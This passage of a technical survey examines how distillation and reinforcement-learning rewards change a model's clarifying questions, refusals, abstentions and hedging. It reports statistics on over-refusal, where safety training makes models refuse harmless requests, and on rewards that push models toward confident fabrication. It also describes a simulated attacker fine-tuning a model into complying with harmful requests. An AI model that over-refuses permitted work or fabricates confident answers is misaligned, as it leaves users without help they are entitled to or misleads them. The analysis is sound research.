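Filters can do more damage than chance. Developers often sample several responses and keep those with a correct final answer. If a response with behavior $b$ passes the filter with probability $a_b$, the rate of behavior $S$ afterwards is

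$$\pi'(S \mid x) = \frac{a_S\,\pi(S \mid x)}{\sum_b a_b\,\pi(b \mid x)}$$

A clarifying question has no final answer, so $a_S$ is zero and so is the new rate. If a checker mistakenly accepts 10% of clarifying questions and accepts 60% of other responses, the rate falls from 2% to 0.34%. If it instead accepted every clarifying question on prompts that people have labeled ambiguous, the rate would rise to 3.3%. A correctness filter also rejects abstentions. When a question has no right answer, every response fails, so the filter removes the prompt from the training set along with its abstentions.

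Some filters favor the safe behavior. In the ThinkSafe method, a model responds to harmful requests under an added instruction to refuse, and a safety classifier discards the harmful responses. The model then fine-tunes on the rest without the instruction. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) reproduced the method on the small reasoning model Qwen3 0.6B. Harmful responses to HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, fell from 83.2% to 7.6%, but refusals of harmless requests from the WildBenign set rose from 0.2% to 24.4%. The harmless half of the training data came straight from the original model, which rarely refused such requests, so a model that copied it perfectly would probably have rarely refused them too. The fine-tuned model seems to have extended its refusals from harmful requests to harmless ones.

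Data that include the teacher's probabilities can also lose the tail. A vocabulary can hold more than 100,000 tokens, so developers usually keep only the top $k$ at each position. Suppose those tokens have total probability $Q$, and the loss sums the forward KL terms over them alone. The loss is then lowest when the student gives each kept token its teacher probability divided by $Q$ and gives every other token zero, even though the teacher gave those other tokens a total probability of $1 - Q$.

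How much this affects clarifying questions depends on $k$ and on how many ways the questions begin. A token with a probability of 2% can rank no lower than 50th, so $k = 50$ always keeps it. If the 2% is split evenly among ten openings, each has 0.2%, and some could rank as low as 500th. They usually rank much higher because a few tokens have most of the probability, but a very small $k$ could still drop them all.

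Guo, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety*, use a partial fix in a method called ROPD. They put everything outside the top $K$ into one bucket, with total probability $\bar{p}$ for the teacher and $\bar{\pi}$ for the student:

$$\ell = \sum_{v \in \text{top-}K} p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{\pi(v)} + \bar{p}\log\frac{\bar{p}}{\bar{\pi}}$$

The bucket term stops the student from removing all probability from the tail, but it doesn't control how the tail's probability is divided among different outputs. If the teacher's bucket contains 2% clarifying questions and 1% gibberish, a student with 3% gibberish and no clarifying questions matches the total exactly.

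### How distillation works

In each step of distillation, either the teacher or the student writes a response to a prompt. Both models then compute their probabilities for the next token at every position, and an update moves the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's. Each response therefore provides far more information than its wording alone. For example, even when the teacher's response names an actress, its probabilities for the first token include the 2% it gave to "Which".

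Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, trace this idea to 2015 work by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues. They credit *MiniLLM* (2024) with bringing reverse KL to the distillation of generative language models. Generalized knowledge distillation (GKD), from the same year, trained students on their own outputs, including their mistakes. This addresses a weakness of training only on the teacher's responses, which don't show the student what to do after making an error that the teacher wouldn't make.

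The choice of writer and the choice of divergence are separate, which makes the phrase "forward KL" ambiguous:

| Text written by | Divergence at each token | Divergence between whole responses |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Forward | Forward |
| Student | Reverse | Reverse |
| Student | Forward | Neither |

The last combination is common in the safety papers, and it suits rare behavior that begins with the first token. Suppose the teacher opens with a question 2% of the time and the student only 0.01%. For a token $v$ with logit $z_v$, the gradients are

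$$\text{forward: } \frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi)}{\partial z_v} = \pi(v) - p(v) \qquad \text{reverse: } \frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p)}{\partial z_v} = \pi(v)\left[\log\frac{\pi(v)}{p(v)} - \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p)\right]$$

For the opening of the question, the forward KL gradient is −0.0199 and the reverse KL gradient is −0.0005. Both raise the logit, but the forward gradient is about 37 times as large. Both losses compare the full distributions at the first position, so they provide this signal even if the student hasn't asked a question. A version of reverse KL that takes less compute scores only the tokens the student sampled, so it would get a signal about the question only once in 10,000 responses.

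Student-written text is less helpful for teaching behavior that comes later in a response. If the student never writes "Let me check which film you mean," the loss never includes the teacher's probabilities for what follows. In *EOPSA*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured a related problem with refusal. They had a student start answering harmful requests and then let a refusing teacher take over. The longer the student's part, the less often the teacher made the response safe. They therefore kept training responses short until the student improved. On Qwen3 1.7B, the average rate of safe responses was 86.1% with this method and 82.8% with a fixed limit of 1,024 tokens. A teacher that asks clarifying questions would probably lose its influence even sooner, since there is little point in asking which film the user means after the student has named an actress.

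Developers can also mix the two directions. The simplest mixture adds half of each divergence. Another, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares both models with their average, $m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p + \pi)$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p, \pi) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,m)$$

The half-and-half mixture and the Jensen–Shannon divergence differ greatly when a behavior vanishes. If the target is 90/8/2 and the student drops questions to reach 92/8/0, the mixture is infinite because it includes forward KL. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is only 0.007, so it puts almost no pressure on the student to produce questions again.

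### Making a teacher out of the same model

A teacher model that asks questions 2% of the time can pass on a rate of at most 2%. The model itself, given an extra instruction, may be a better teacher. In the previous section's invented audit, the model asked questions in about 70% of cases when the prompt invited them. Training the model to behave the same way without the invitation would make 70% the target.

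Several groups did this with refusal in 2026. In OPSA, a method from Fu and colleagues, the teacher is a frozen copy of the student. The teacher receives harmful prompts with an added instruction to refuse briefly, and harmless prompts with one to help directly. The student writes the responses without these instructions, and the loss compares the two models at every token. The models differ mainly in the first ten tokens, where responses open with words such as "Sure" or "Here," and the difference fades after about the 30th.

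The choice of instruction strongly affects the trained model's behavior. Fu and colleagues generated 30 candidates and measured each one's *teacher flip rate*, the share of harmful requests for which adding the instruction turned an unsafe response into a safe one. They then trained with three of them. On Qwen3 0.6B, a mild instruction with a flip rate of 11% led to an average safety score of 64.2, and a strict one with a rate of 77.5% led to 84.4. Refusals of WildBenign's harmless requests also rose on this model, from 0.3% with the mild instruction to 23.5% with the strict one, which seems to contradict their conclusion that over-refusal did not rise with the flip rate. An equivalent test for clarifying questions would take little compute and no training. It would count how often the instruction produces a question on ambiguous prompts and how often it does so on their clear partners.

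Across five models, OPSA's safety score was on average 4.0 points higher than ThinkSafe's, and reasoning scores were 3.0 points higher. Fu and colleagues attribute the gain to training on the student's own text with a signal at every token. That is plausible, but OPSA also explicitly instructs its teacher not to refuse harmless requests, whereas ThinkSafe only samples responses to them. That instruction could explain part of OPSA's lower over-refusal.

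These instructions could suppress other safe behaviors. The refusing teacher must not partially comply with disclaimers or offer a safer version of what the user wanted. The helpful teacher must answer directly and completely, which discourages it from asking clarifying questions, such as which film the user means. The harmless half of the training could therefore nearly eliminate clarifying questions while the refusal scores improve. Fu and colleagues didn't measure this.

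Three other methods change the teacher or the part of the loss that counts:

- Liu and colleagues use a teacher with refusal guidelines, but train only on tokens where the teacher turns toward caution, such as "But" where the student would continue with "First." These are about 2% of the tokens. With this method, the rate of safe responses rose from 74.0% to 99.7% on Qwen3 32B, while over-refusal rose from 1.4% to 7.4%.
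- Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyAlign*, give the teacher a written set of safety rules and have another model invent requests that break them. They keep the requests where the rules change the response most. On Qwen2.5 7B, the average rate of harmful responses fell from 31.5% to 7.0%. Full compliance with harmless prompts that merely look dangerous fell from 94.4% to 88.8%, less than the fall to 81.6% after ordinary fine-tuning.
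- Li, An and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSteer*, build the teacher by steering, with a vector that makes the model refuse nearly everything. They train on only 100 harmful prompts and apply the loss to just 50 tokens associated with refusal.

None of these filters would preserve a behavior that the teacher shows 2% of the time. Liu and colleagues' filter chooses positions by comparing each model's most probable token. On an ambiguous prompt, a teacher that outputs a clarifying question 2% of the time has the same most probable token as a student that never does, so the filter would skip that position. The filter could work with a teacher that usually outputs a question, but it would need a new list of tokens that signal one.

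SafeSteer's loss sums $\pi(v)\log[\pi(v)/p(v)]$ over the 50 tokens without rescaling their probabilities to sum to one. Each term is lowest when $\pi(v)$ is $p(v)/e$, or about 37% of the teacher's probability. The method can clearly increase refusals, but matching the teacher's refusal rate doesn't minimize its loss. Rescaling the probabilities cut harmful responses further on three of four models, including from 1.5% to 0.2% on Qwen2.5 7B, but weakened general ability on all four.

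### Forward or reverse KL for refusal

Wu and colleagues and Li and colleagues both argue that reverse KL is the natural choice for safety. They reason that a model needs only one effective way to refuse, so it can settle on the teacher's most confident behavior. A model that covered the teacher's whole distribution would also reproduce improbable responses that may be unsafe.

The argument is sound when the teacher has an unsafe tail and the student lacks the capacity or training to match the teacher exactly. The direction matters only to the extent that the student falls short. The argument is weaker for SafeSteer's own teacher, which had hardly any unsafe tail to avoid and gave harmful responses to at most 0.07% of the test requests on average.

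A student can fail to match its teacher because it confuses two kinds of prompt. Suppose the teacher asks a clarifying question on 70% of ambiguous prompts and 0.1% of clear ones, but the student can't tell them apart and must use a single rate for both. With equal numbers of each, forward KL is lowest at the ordinary average of the teacher's probabilities, and reverse KL at their geometric mean, rescaled to sum to one. The student would ask 35% of the time under forward KL, which would bother users whose prompts were clear, and 4.6% of the time under reverse KL, which would seldom help users whose prompts were ambiguous.

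Reverse KL can also produce more interventions than forward KL. If a teacher refuses 99.9% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones that resemble them, the same calculation gives a refusal rate of 55% under forward KL and 91% under reverse KL. Reverse KL avoids whatever the teacher almost never does, which here is answering a harmful request and in the previous example was asking about a clear request. The effect on over-refusal therefore depends on which behavior the teacher comes closest to ruling out, and a result from one teacher may not carry over to another.

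The experiments don't settle the matter either:

| Method | Teacher | Divergence used | Comparison of directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPSA | Same model with instructions to refuse or help | Half of each | Safety and over-refusal, on one 0.6B model |
| EOPSA | Same model with refusal guidelines | Forward | Safety and reasoning; forward best |
| SafeSteer | Same model steered toward refusal | Reverse | Math and coding; reverse best |
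| PolicyAlign | Same model with written safety rules | Reverse | None |

When Li and colleagues replaced reverse KL with forward KL, the average score on math and coding fell, for example from 53.8 to 49.5 on Qwen2.5 7B. This shows only that reverse KL did less damage to other skills, though they take it as confirmation that reverse KL is better for learning to refuse.

Liu and colleagues compared forward KL, reverse KL, the Jensen–Shannon divergence and the version that scores only sampled tokens. Forward KL had the best average safety and reasoning scores. Those averages exclude over-refusal, the measure that would worsen if forward KL pushed the model too strongly toward refusal. The loss also covered only harmful prompts and tokens chosen for their relevance to safety, which limited how much of the teacher's unwanted tail forward KL could copy.

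Fu and colleagues provide the most informative comparison because they measured both harmful responses and over-refusal. Their safety score averages three tests of harmful responses and two of over-refusal, so harmful responses make up three-fifths of the score. The last column below weights the two kinds of error equally. All values are percentages or points out of 100.

| Divergence | Harmful responses | Over-refusal | Safety score | With equal weights |
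|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 11.83 | 10.25 | 88.80 | 89.0 |
| Reverse | 13.55 | 8.49 | 88.48 | 89.0 |
| Half of each | 15.42 | 6.41 | 88.18 | 89.1 |

Forward KL leads by 0.62 points on the original score, but the lead disappears when the score's weights change. Forward KL produced the fewest harmful responses and the most over-refusal, while the mixture produced the most harmful responses and the least over-refusal.

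Even that difference may be noise, because each row comes from a single training run. A mixture of two objectives should normally score between them, but here it falls outside their range on both errors, which suggests that something other than the direction of the divergence affected the results. In separate runs on the same model, Fu and colleagues varied the number of harmless training prompts while keeping the instruction fixed. Across those runs, the standard deviation was 18 points for refusals on WildBenign and 1.3 points for the safety score, about twice the 0.62-point gap between forward KL and the mixture. Those runs used much smaller training sets, so they probably varied more than the runs in the table would. But without repeated runs, the gap doesn't justify choosing one divergence over another.

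For refusal, then, the direction of the KL divergence seems to matter less than the teacher and the mix of prompts. But if the teacher rarely asks clarifying questions, forward KL is the better starting point for preserving them, because the argument for reverse KL treats the teacher's low-probability outputs as expendable, and those include the questions. If the teacher asks 70% of the time on ambiguous prompts, either direction could work, and the developer should compare them on both ambiguous and clear prompts, with several runs of each.

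### Prompt templates

A chat model receives a user's message inside a *template*, which adds special markers that show who is speaking. The model learned its behavior with those markers, so changing them changes the probabilities of its responses. Guo and colleagues found that the original Llama 2 7B gave harmful responses to 1.7% of 700 harmful prompts in its own chat template and 18.6% in a minimal one. The same weights are therefore a much less safe teacher when used with the minimal template.

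Their experiment shows how closely a student can follow such a difference. They simulated an attacker who fine-tunes a model to write database queries and comply with harmful requests, which raised the rate of harmful responses to 60% or more. ROPD repairs the model with two frozen teachers. The student learns from the original model on harmful prompts and from the compromised model on database tasks, so that it keeps the new skill. (Despite its name, the published training procedure computes the loss on stored examples, and the student generates no text during training.) The table gives the rate of harmful responses for the original model and for the repaired students, with one value for each of the three attack templates. The repair and the test used the same template.

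| Model | Original, minimal template | Repaired, minimal template | Original, chat template | Repaired, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 18.6% | 19.3–28.3% | 1.7% | 2.1–2.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29.6% | 22.6–28.4% | 9.3% | 6.6–11.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.7% | 7.1–11.6% | 2.4% | 5.1–5.6% |

The repaired students mostly ended up near their teacher's rate in the template used for the repair. Gemma 2 was an exception. In the attacker's own template, the original model gave harmful responses 49.9% of the time, and the repaired version only 9.3%. The overall pattern still fits the theory's prediction that distillation copies the teacher's rate under the conditions of training. A developer who measures the teacher in one template and trains in another may therefore copy the wrong rate.

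The template also affects how much safe behavior a model loses when the training data have nothing to do with safety. Budathoki and colleagues distilled three small chat models from larger ones on Dolly, a set of harmless instructions, using a mixture of forward KL and ordinary fine-tuning. They tested every model in the chat template. For Gemma 2 2B on SORRY-Bench, another set of harmful requests, the rate of harmful responses rose from 16.0% to 51.4% when training used the chat template, but only to 19.2% when it used plain text. For Qwen2.5 3B on HarmBench, the rate rose from 17.7% to 30.8% with the chat template and barely changed with plain text.

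The larger models were trained to refuse, but that didn't prevent the loss of refusals. A teacher can pass on its refusals only where they show up in its probabilities, which rarely happens on harmless instructions. Fine-tuning Gemma on the same data in the chat template without a teacher gave almost the same result, 53.2%. The obvious remedy is to add harmful prompts and train on the teacher's probabilities for them too.

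Budathoki and colleagues also gave the teacher and student different templates. The damage seems to have come mainly from using the chat template for both, although they concluded that the student's template was the main cause. Gemma's rate on SORRY-Bench was 18.3% with the chat template for the student alone, 16.9% for the teacher alone, and 51.4% for both. LLaMA 3.2 3B followed the same pattern on HarmBench, at 13.4%, 11.4% and 39.8%.

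Using plain text to protect safe behavior also weakened what the students were supposed to learn. In all three models, scores for following instructions rose less than they did with the chat template. The same presumably applies to clarifying questions, so plain-text examples of them might do little for a model that users reach through a chat template.

### Choosing a method

A developer who already has good clarifying questions, or can write a few hundred, can start with supervised fine-tuning. It needs no teacher model, and the share of examples that ask a clarifying question is easy to count. Each ambiguous prompt should be paired with a clear one that gets a direct answer, and the set should include some of the harmful, unanswerable and ordinary prompts on which the model already behaves well.

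If the model can ask when invited but seldom does otherwise, self-distillation from an instructed copy is more attractive. It trains on the model's own text and can reduce general ability less, as the reasoning scores for OPSA suggest. The instruction should allow every behavior the developer wants to keep, since the student will also learn its prohibitions. Freezing the teacher is the safer default. When Liu and colleagues replaced the teacher with the current student every 100 steps, average safety rose from 83.5% to 91.6%, but average reasoning fell from 60.5% to 55.4%. If the teacher changes during training, the student also has no fixed rate of the behavior to copy.

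If the model can't ask sensible questions even when prompted to, the developer needs examples or a different teacher. If the teacher rarely asks questions, training on its full next-token probabilities with forward KL preserves more of that behavior than training on a handful of its samples.

The failures leave different traces, which an auditor can look for in the training data and in the matched prompts described in the previous section:

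| Failure | Sign |
|---|---|
| The examples contain no clarifying questions | The rate falls throughout training, while the rate when invited holds up for longer |
| A filter removes questions or abstentions | Their share drops between the raw samples and the final training set |
| The student copies the form of the behavior without learning when to use it | The rate rises about as much on clear prompts as on ambiguous ones |
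| Top-$k$ storage cuts the tail | Common behaviors match the teacher, but the log-probability of the question's opening falls sharply |
| Reverse KL gives too weak a signal | The student's rate stays near its old level, far below the teacher's |
| The teacher's instruction is too strict | Harmful responses fall, but refusals of harmless lookalikes rise and hedges or questions disappear |
| The training template differs from the deployed one | The behavior appears in the training template but not in the product |

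## Setting rewards for refusing, abstaining and hedging

A model that has just learned to admit ignorance can lose the behavior in the next stage of training, reinforcement learning. The usual reward for math, coding and factual questions is one point for a correct answer and zero for any other response, so admitting ignorance earns no more than a wrong answer.

### When guessing pays

If a policy would answer a question correctly with probability $p$, then under the usual reward, answering gets an average reward of $p$ and abstaining gets zero, so answering is better even if $p$ is one in a thousand. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this incentive explains why confident falsehoods survive post-training. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine graded responses as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. A language model grades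 the tenth, WildBench, with a rubric that may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains fabrications. Developers use benchmarks to choose between models, and RLVR typically uses the same kind of check as its reward.

The remedy is to charge for errors. If a wrong answer costs $\lambda$ points, answering beats abstaining when

$$p - \lambda(1-p) > 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

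A developer who wants answers only above a confidence threshold $t$ sets the right-hand side equal to $t$, which gives $\lambda = t/(1-t)$. For $t = 0.75$, the penalty is 3. A policy with an 80% chance of being right then earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 on average by answering. With a 70% chance it loses 0.2, so it does better to abstain. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for this threshold, which must be a slip, since a penalty of 2 puts the threshold at 67%.)

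*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) describes an equivalent version in which abstaining earns $t$ points and errors earn zero. For $t = 0.75$, the penalty version multiplies these rewards by four and then shifts them down. The threshold stays the same, but the wider spread of rewards has more weight relative to a fixed divergence penalty.

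No single confidence threshold for answering suits every question, since a wrong guess about an acronym does less harm than one about an elevator's weight limit. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that an earlier method, TruthRL, fixes the penalty for wrong answers at 1, which sets the threshold at 50%, and that another, Reinforced Hesitation, trains a separate model for each penalty. Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the scoring rule in the prompt, so that a single model can abstain more when the penalty for errors is higher.

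Kalai and colleagues tested models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three-quarters wrong, yet its accuracy was slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which abstained often and made far fewer errors. When the prompts stated the scoring rule, GPT-5-mini became the more accurate of the two. Kalai and colleagues also had Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This simple safeguard reduced errors on all four models but also reduced accuracy, so a team that chose models by accuracy alone would reject it.

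The penalty helps only if the policy's confidence separates questions it will probably get right from those it won't. Suppose a policy is right 60% of the time but is equally confident in every answer. With a penalty of 3, answering everything earns −0.6 per question on average, so the policy does best by always abstaining, even on the 60% it would have answered correctly. At 80% accuracy, it should answer everything. A developer who raises the penalty on a policy with poor self-knowledge may therefore see no change at first, then a sudden switch to abstaining on every question. In practice, adjusting the abstention reward can give more gradual control. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards substantially reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

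Suppose a user asks "Who played Annie?" and a direct answer names the actress they had in mind half the time. Under the usual reward, answering earns 0.5 on average and asking a clarifying question earns zero. With a penalty of 3 for wrong answers, answering earns −1 on average, so the question, scored as an abstention, does better. The penalty still undervalues the question, because the question may lead to a correct answer on the next turn. Counting that benefit requires a reward over several turns. Neither the usual reward nor the penalty can reinforce a question or an abstention that the policy never samples.

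### What happens without unanswerable problems

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how the usual reward affects abstention. They trained two base models and two instruction-tuned ones on DeepScaleR, about 40,000 competition math problems, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They tested the models on unanswerable questions from three sources: math word problems (UMWP), factual questions such as where all aliens are located (SelfAware), and problems they made themselves. They counted an abstention only if the model put the exact words "I don't know" in its final answer box. They call this refusal, although none of the questions was harmful.

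Abstention fell in all four models. On UMWP, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct abstained 30% of the time before training and 8% afterwards, and the other three models ended at 1% or less. The largest relative drops exceeded 80%. Every training problem had an answer, so abstaining could never earn a reward.

To restore the behavior, Shi and colleagues built a dataset called Synthetic Unanswerable Math (SUM). They used OpenAI's o3-mini to make DeepScaleR problems unanswerable, for instance by deleting a key condition or by replacing "the set {1, 2, 3, …, 2015}" with "the set of some positive integers." About 87% of the rewrites passed a manual check. They replaced 10% of the training problems with SUM problems and gave one point for abstaining on those. On the remaining problems, a correct answer still earned one point and an abstention earned none. The table compares training without and with the SUM problems,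 and its last column is the average of five math tests.

| Model | Abstains on UMWP | Abstains on SelfAware | Abstains on SUM test | Accuracy on answerable math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 1% → 73% | 52.8% → 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 2% → 90% | 53.4% → 49.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 0% → 75% | 33.8% → 31.8% |
| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 0% → 1% | 49.4% → 47.2% |

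Three models went from almost never abstaining to abstaining on most unanswerable questions, but their accuracy fell by two to four points. The largest drops on any one test, up to ten points, were on a set of only 40 competition problems, so the exact loss is uncertain.

The 1.5B model hardly recovered until 30% of the problems were unanswerable, when its average abstention rate jumped to about 90%. It probably needed that many because it began with almost no abstentions to reward, and more unanswerable problems gave it more chances to produce one. Its accuracy fell by two points with 10% unanswerable problems even though it barely abstained more, which suggests that some of the accuracy loss in the other models may not have come from abstaining.

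This reward includes no penalty for errors, so the threshold for answering comes from the mix of problems. If a problem is unanswerable with probability $u$ and the policy would otherwise solve it with probability $c$, abstaining earns $u$ and answering earns $(1-u)c$. Abstaining is better when

$$c < \frac{u}{1-u}$$

For a policy that can't tell answerable problems from unanswerable ones, $u$ is the unanswerable share of the training set. The threshold is then 11% with a 10% mix, 43% with a 30% mix and 100% with a 50% mix. A policy would give up first on hard but solvable problems. The results roughly fit this. With a 50% mix, accuracy on answerable problems fell from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama, but it hardly changed for Qwen2.5 7B Instruct.

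Shi and colleagues trained the models only on math, so they take the improvement on SelfAware as evidence that the models learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge. But they tested only the unanswerable factual questions, and a model that said "I don't know" to every factual question would score 100% on those. The 99% could therefore reflect real judgment or a habit of abstaining outside math. The math tests rule out habitual abstaining only on math problems.

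### Reasoning models and unanswerable questions

The loss of abstention extends beyond one dataset. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. They counted a response as an abstention if it expressed uncertainty, gave caveats or pointed out what was missing, so their measure also includes many hedges and clarifying questions. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the instruction-tuned models they came from. They abstained less even on math and science, the subjects of their reasoning training.

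That comparison is weaker evidence about rewards than it seems, because both reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, learned from written reasoning traces through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The drop could come from training on examples that always end in an answer. The open Tülu 3 models allow a cleaner test because their developers released a checkpoint after each training stage. On most kinds of question, abstention improved during SFT and DPO, then declined during RLVR, which trained the models on math and checkable instructions. On questions with missing context, however, abstention dropped sharply during SFT, possibly because the training data contained few such questions.

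When Kirichenko and colleagues let s1.1 reason for up to 4,096 tokens instead of 512, its accuracy rose, but abstention stayed flat on one set of unanswerable math problems and fell on another. The reasoning often expressed doubt that was missing from the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models could detect that a question was unanswerable but answered it anyway. Abstention therefore seems to be suppressed rather than erased, and a system prompt describing when to abstain did raise its rate.

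The reward can also apply to the reasoning itself. A model that keeps working on a problem with missing information eventually has to make something up. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models wrote at least as much about unanswerable questions as about answerable ones, and that rewarding efficient reasoning made them abstain more reliably.

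### Rewarding abstention without encouraging too much of it

Matched pairs of answerable and unanswerable questions reveal the opposite failure, abstaining too often. For AbstentionBench, Kirichenko and colleagues paired math and science problems with unanswerable copies, made by deleting everything before the final question. In one of their illustrations, "My dog was prescribed 5mg/kg Prednisone, how much should I give her?" can't be answered without the dog's weight. With "She weighs 10 kg" added, the answer is 50 mg. A model that abstains both times has learned to abstain on questions about medicine even when it has the information to answer them.

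Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, show how much depends on the reward for the answerable half. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 3B Instruct on 4,600 examples that included abstentions and explanations of what was missing, then applied reinforcement learning with about 30% unanswerable problems. Their algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Besides a point for correct formatting, the rewards were:

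| Response | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | – |
| Wrong or invented answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know," with the missing information correctly identified | −1 | 1 |
| "I don't know," without it | −1 | 0.3 |

This is nearly the reverse of the rule from Kalai and colleagues. On a question known to be answerable, a wild guess earns at least zero and an abstention loses a point, so the policy should always guess. The reward teaches the model to recognize questions that lack information, but gives it no incentive to abstain when a solvable question is too hard. The two kinds of abstention need different rewards, and a developer who wants both would also have to penalize wrong answers.

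The penalty for abstaining on answerable questions also affects how sure the policy should be that something is missing before it abstains. Suppose the policy would solve 60% of the answerable questions and can always identify the missing information. It should then abstain when the chance that the question is unanswerable exceeds 38% without the penalty, or 62% with it. Liang and colleagues tested three penalties and also trained a version without unanswerable questions. The gap in the table below is the abstention rate on unanswerable questions minus the rate on answerable ones.

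| Model | Abstains when unanswerable | Abstains when answerable | Gap (points) | Accuracy when answerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, before training | 9.4% | 18.8% | −9.4 | 48.8% |
| Trained without unanswerable questions | 4.4% | 0.5% | 3.9 | 67.5% |
| No penalty | 82.4% | 36.2% | 46.2 | 46.1% |
| Penalty of 0.5 | 63.9% | 22.8% | 41.1 | 57.1% |
| Penalty of 1 (Abstain-R1) | 68.1% | 20.4% | 47.7 | 57.2% |
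| DeepSeek-V3, for comparison | 58.4% | 10.9% | 47.5 | 77.8% |

The original model abstained twice as often on answerable questions as on unanswerable ones, so an abstention suggested that the question was answerable. Training corrected this, but the version with no penalty separated the two kinds of question almost as well as the one with the full penalty. The penalty mainly made the model less willing to abstain. It cut abstentions on answerable questions from 36.2% to 20.4%, but also cut some correct abstentions. A developer who looked only at the first column would choose the version with no penalty, even though it wrongly abstains more often.

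Liang and colleagues conclude that their method preserves performance on answerable questions, because accuracy on them rose from 48.8% to 57.2%. But Abstain-R1 scored ten points lower on these questions than the version trained without unanswerable ones, and it abstained on about 20 more of every 100. If nothing else changed, about half of those extra abstentions replaced correct answers.

The supervised fine-tuning examples mattered as much as the rewards for teaching the model to explain its abstentions. Abstain-R1 abstained and correctly identified the missing information on 55.1% of unanswerable questions, compared with 8.5% for a version that skipped supervised fine-tuning. The untrained model could do much of this when given five worked examples in the prompt, only one of them unanswerable, which raised its abstention rate on unanswerable questions from 9.4% to 59.2%. These questions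 were clear in meaning but lacked information. Liang and colleagues deliberately left out ambiguous ones like "Who played Annie?", so the model's explanations are similar to clarifying questions but not the same.

### Hedging and stated confidence

Unlike abstaining, hedging gives the user an answer and lets them decide how much to trust it. Most RLVR checkers ignore hedges, so "probably 37" gets the same reward as "37" if the checker can read both. Training then neither rewards nor penalizes hedging directly, but hedging can still change as a side effect of other changes to the model.

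In RLHF the wording does affect the reward. A standard reward model assigns scores $r$ so that the probability of annotators preferring response $A$ to response $B$ is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose annotators can't check the facts and choose a confident version over a hedged version of the same answer 60% of the time. The reward model learns to score the confident version higher by $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$, whether or not the answer is right, so the policy earns more reward by dropping all its hedges. Now suppose the annotators do check, and choose the confident version 80% of the time when the answer is right but only 20% when it is wrong. On questions that the policy gets right with probability $p$, they choose the confident version a fraction $0.2 + 0.6p$ of the time. This fraction is below one half when $p$ is, so a reward model that could recognize such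 questions would favor the hedged version on them.

The evidence that real reward models penalize hedging is mostly indirect. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that rewards favoring confidence and detail push models toward confident fabrication, but it does not measure the bias. A developer can measure the bias in a particular reward model, without training anything, by scoring a few hundred pairs of responses that differ only in whether they hedge. Half the pairs answer questions the policy usually gets right, and half answer questions it usually gets wrong. If the confident version scores higher on both halves, RLHF with that reward model will probably remove hedges that users need.

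An alternative is to have the policy state a numerical confidence $q$ and to reward it for accuracy and honesty together. One such reward uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome. With $c = 1$ for a correct answer and $c = 0$ for a wrong one, it is

$$R = c - w(q - c)^2$$

For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence $q$ equals the true probability $p$ of being right, and it is then $p - wp(1-p)$. With $p = 0.2$ and a weight $w = 1$, an answer stated with 20% confidence earns 0.04 on average, while the same answer stated with certainty earns −0.6. An abstention, scored as a wrong answer with zero confidence, earns 0. This reward therefore favors hedged answers over both overconfident answers and abstentions, so a developer who also wants the model to abstain when it has almost no chance of being right has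 to reward abstentions separately.

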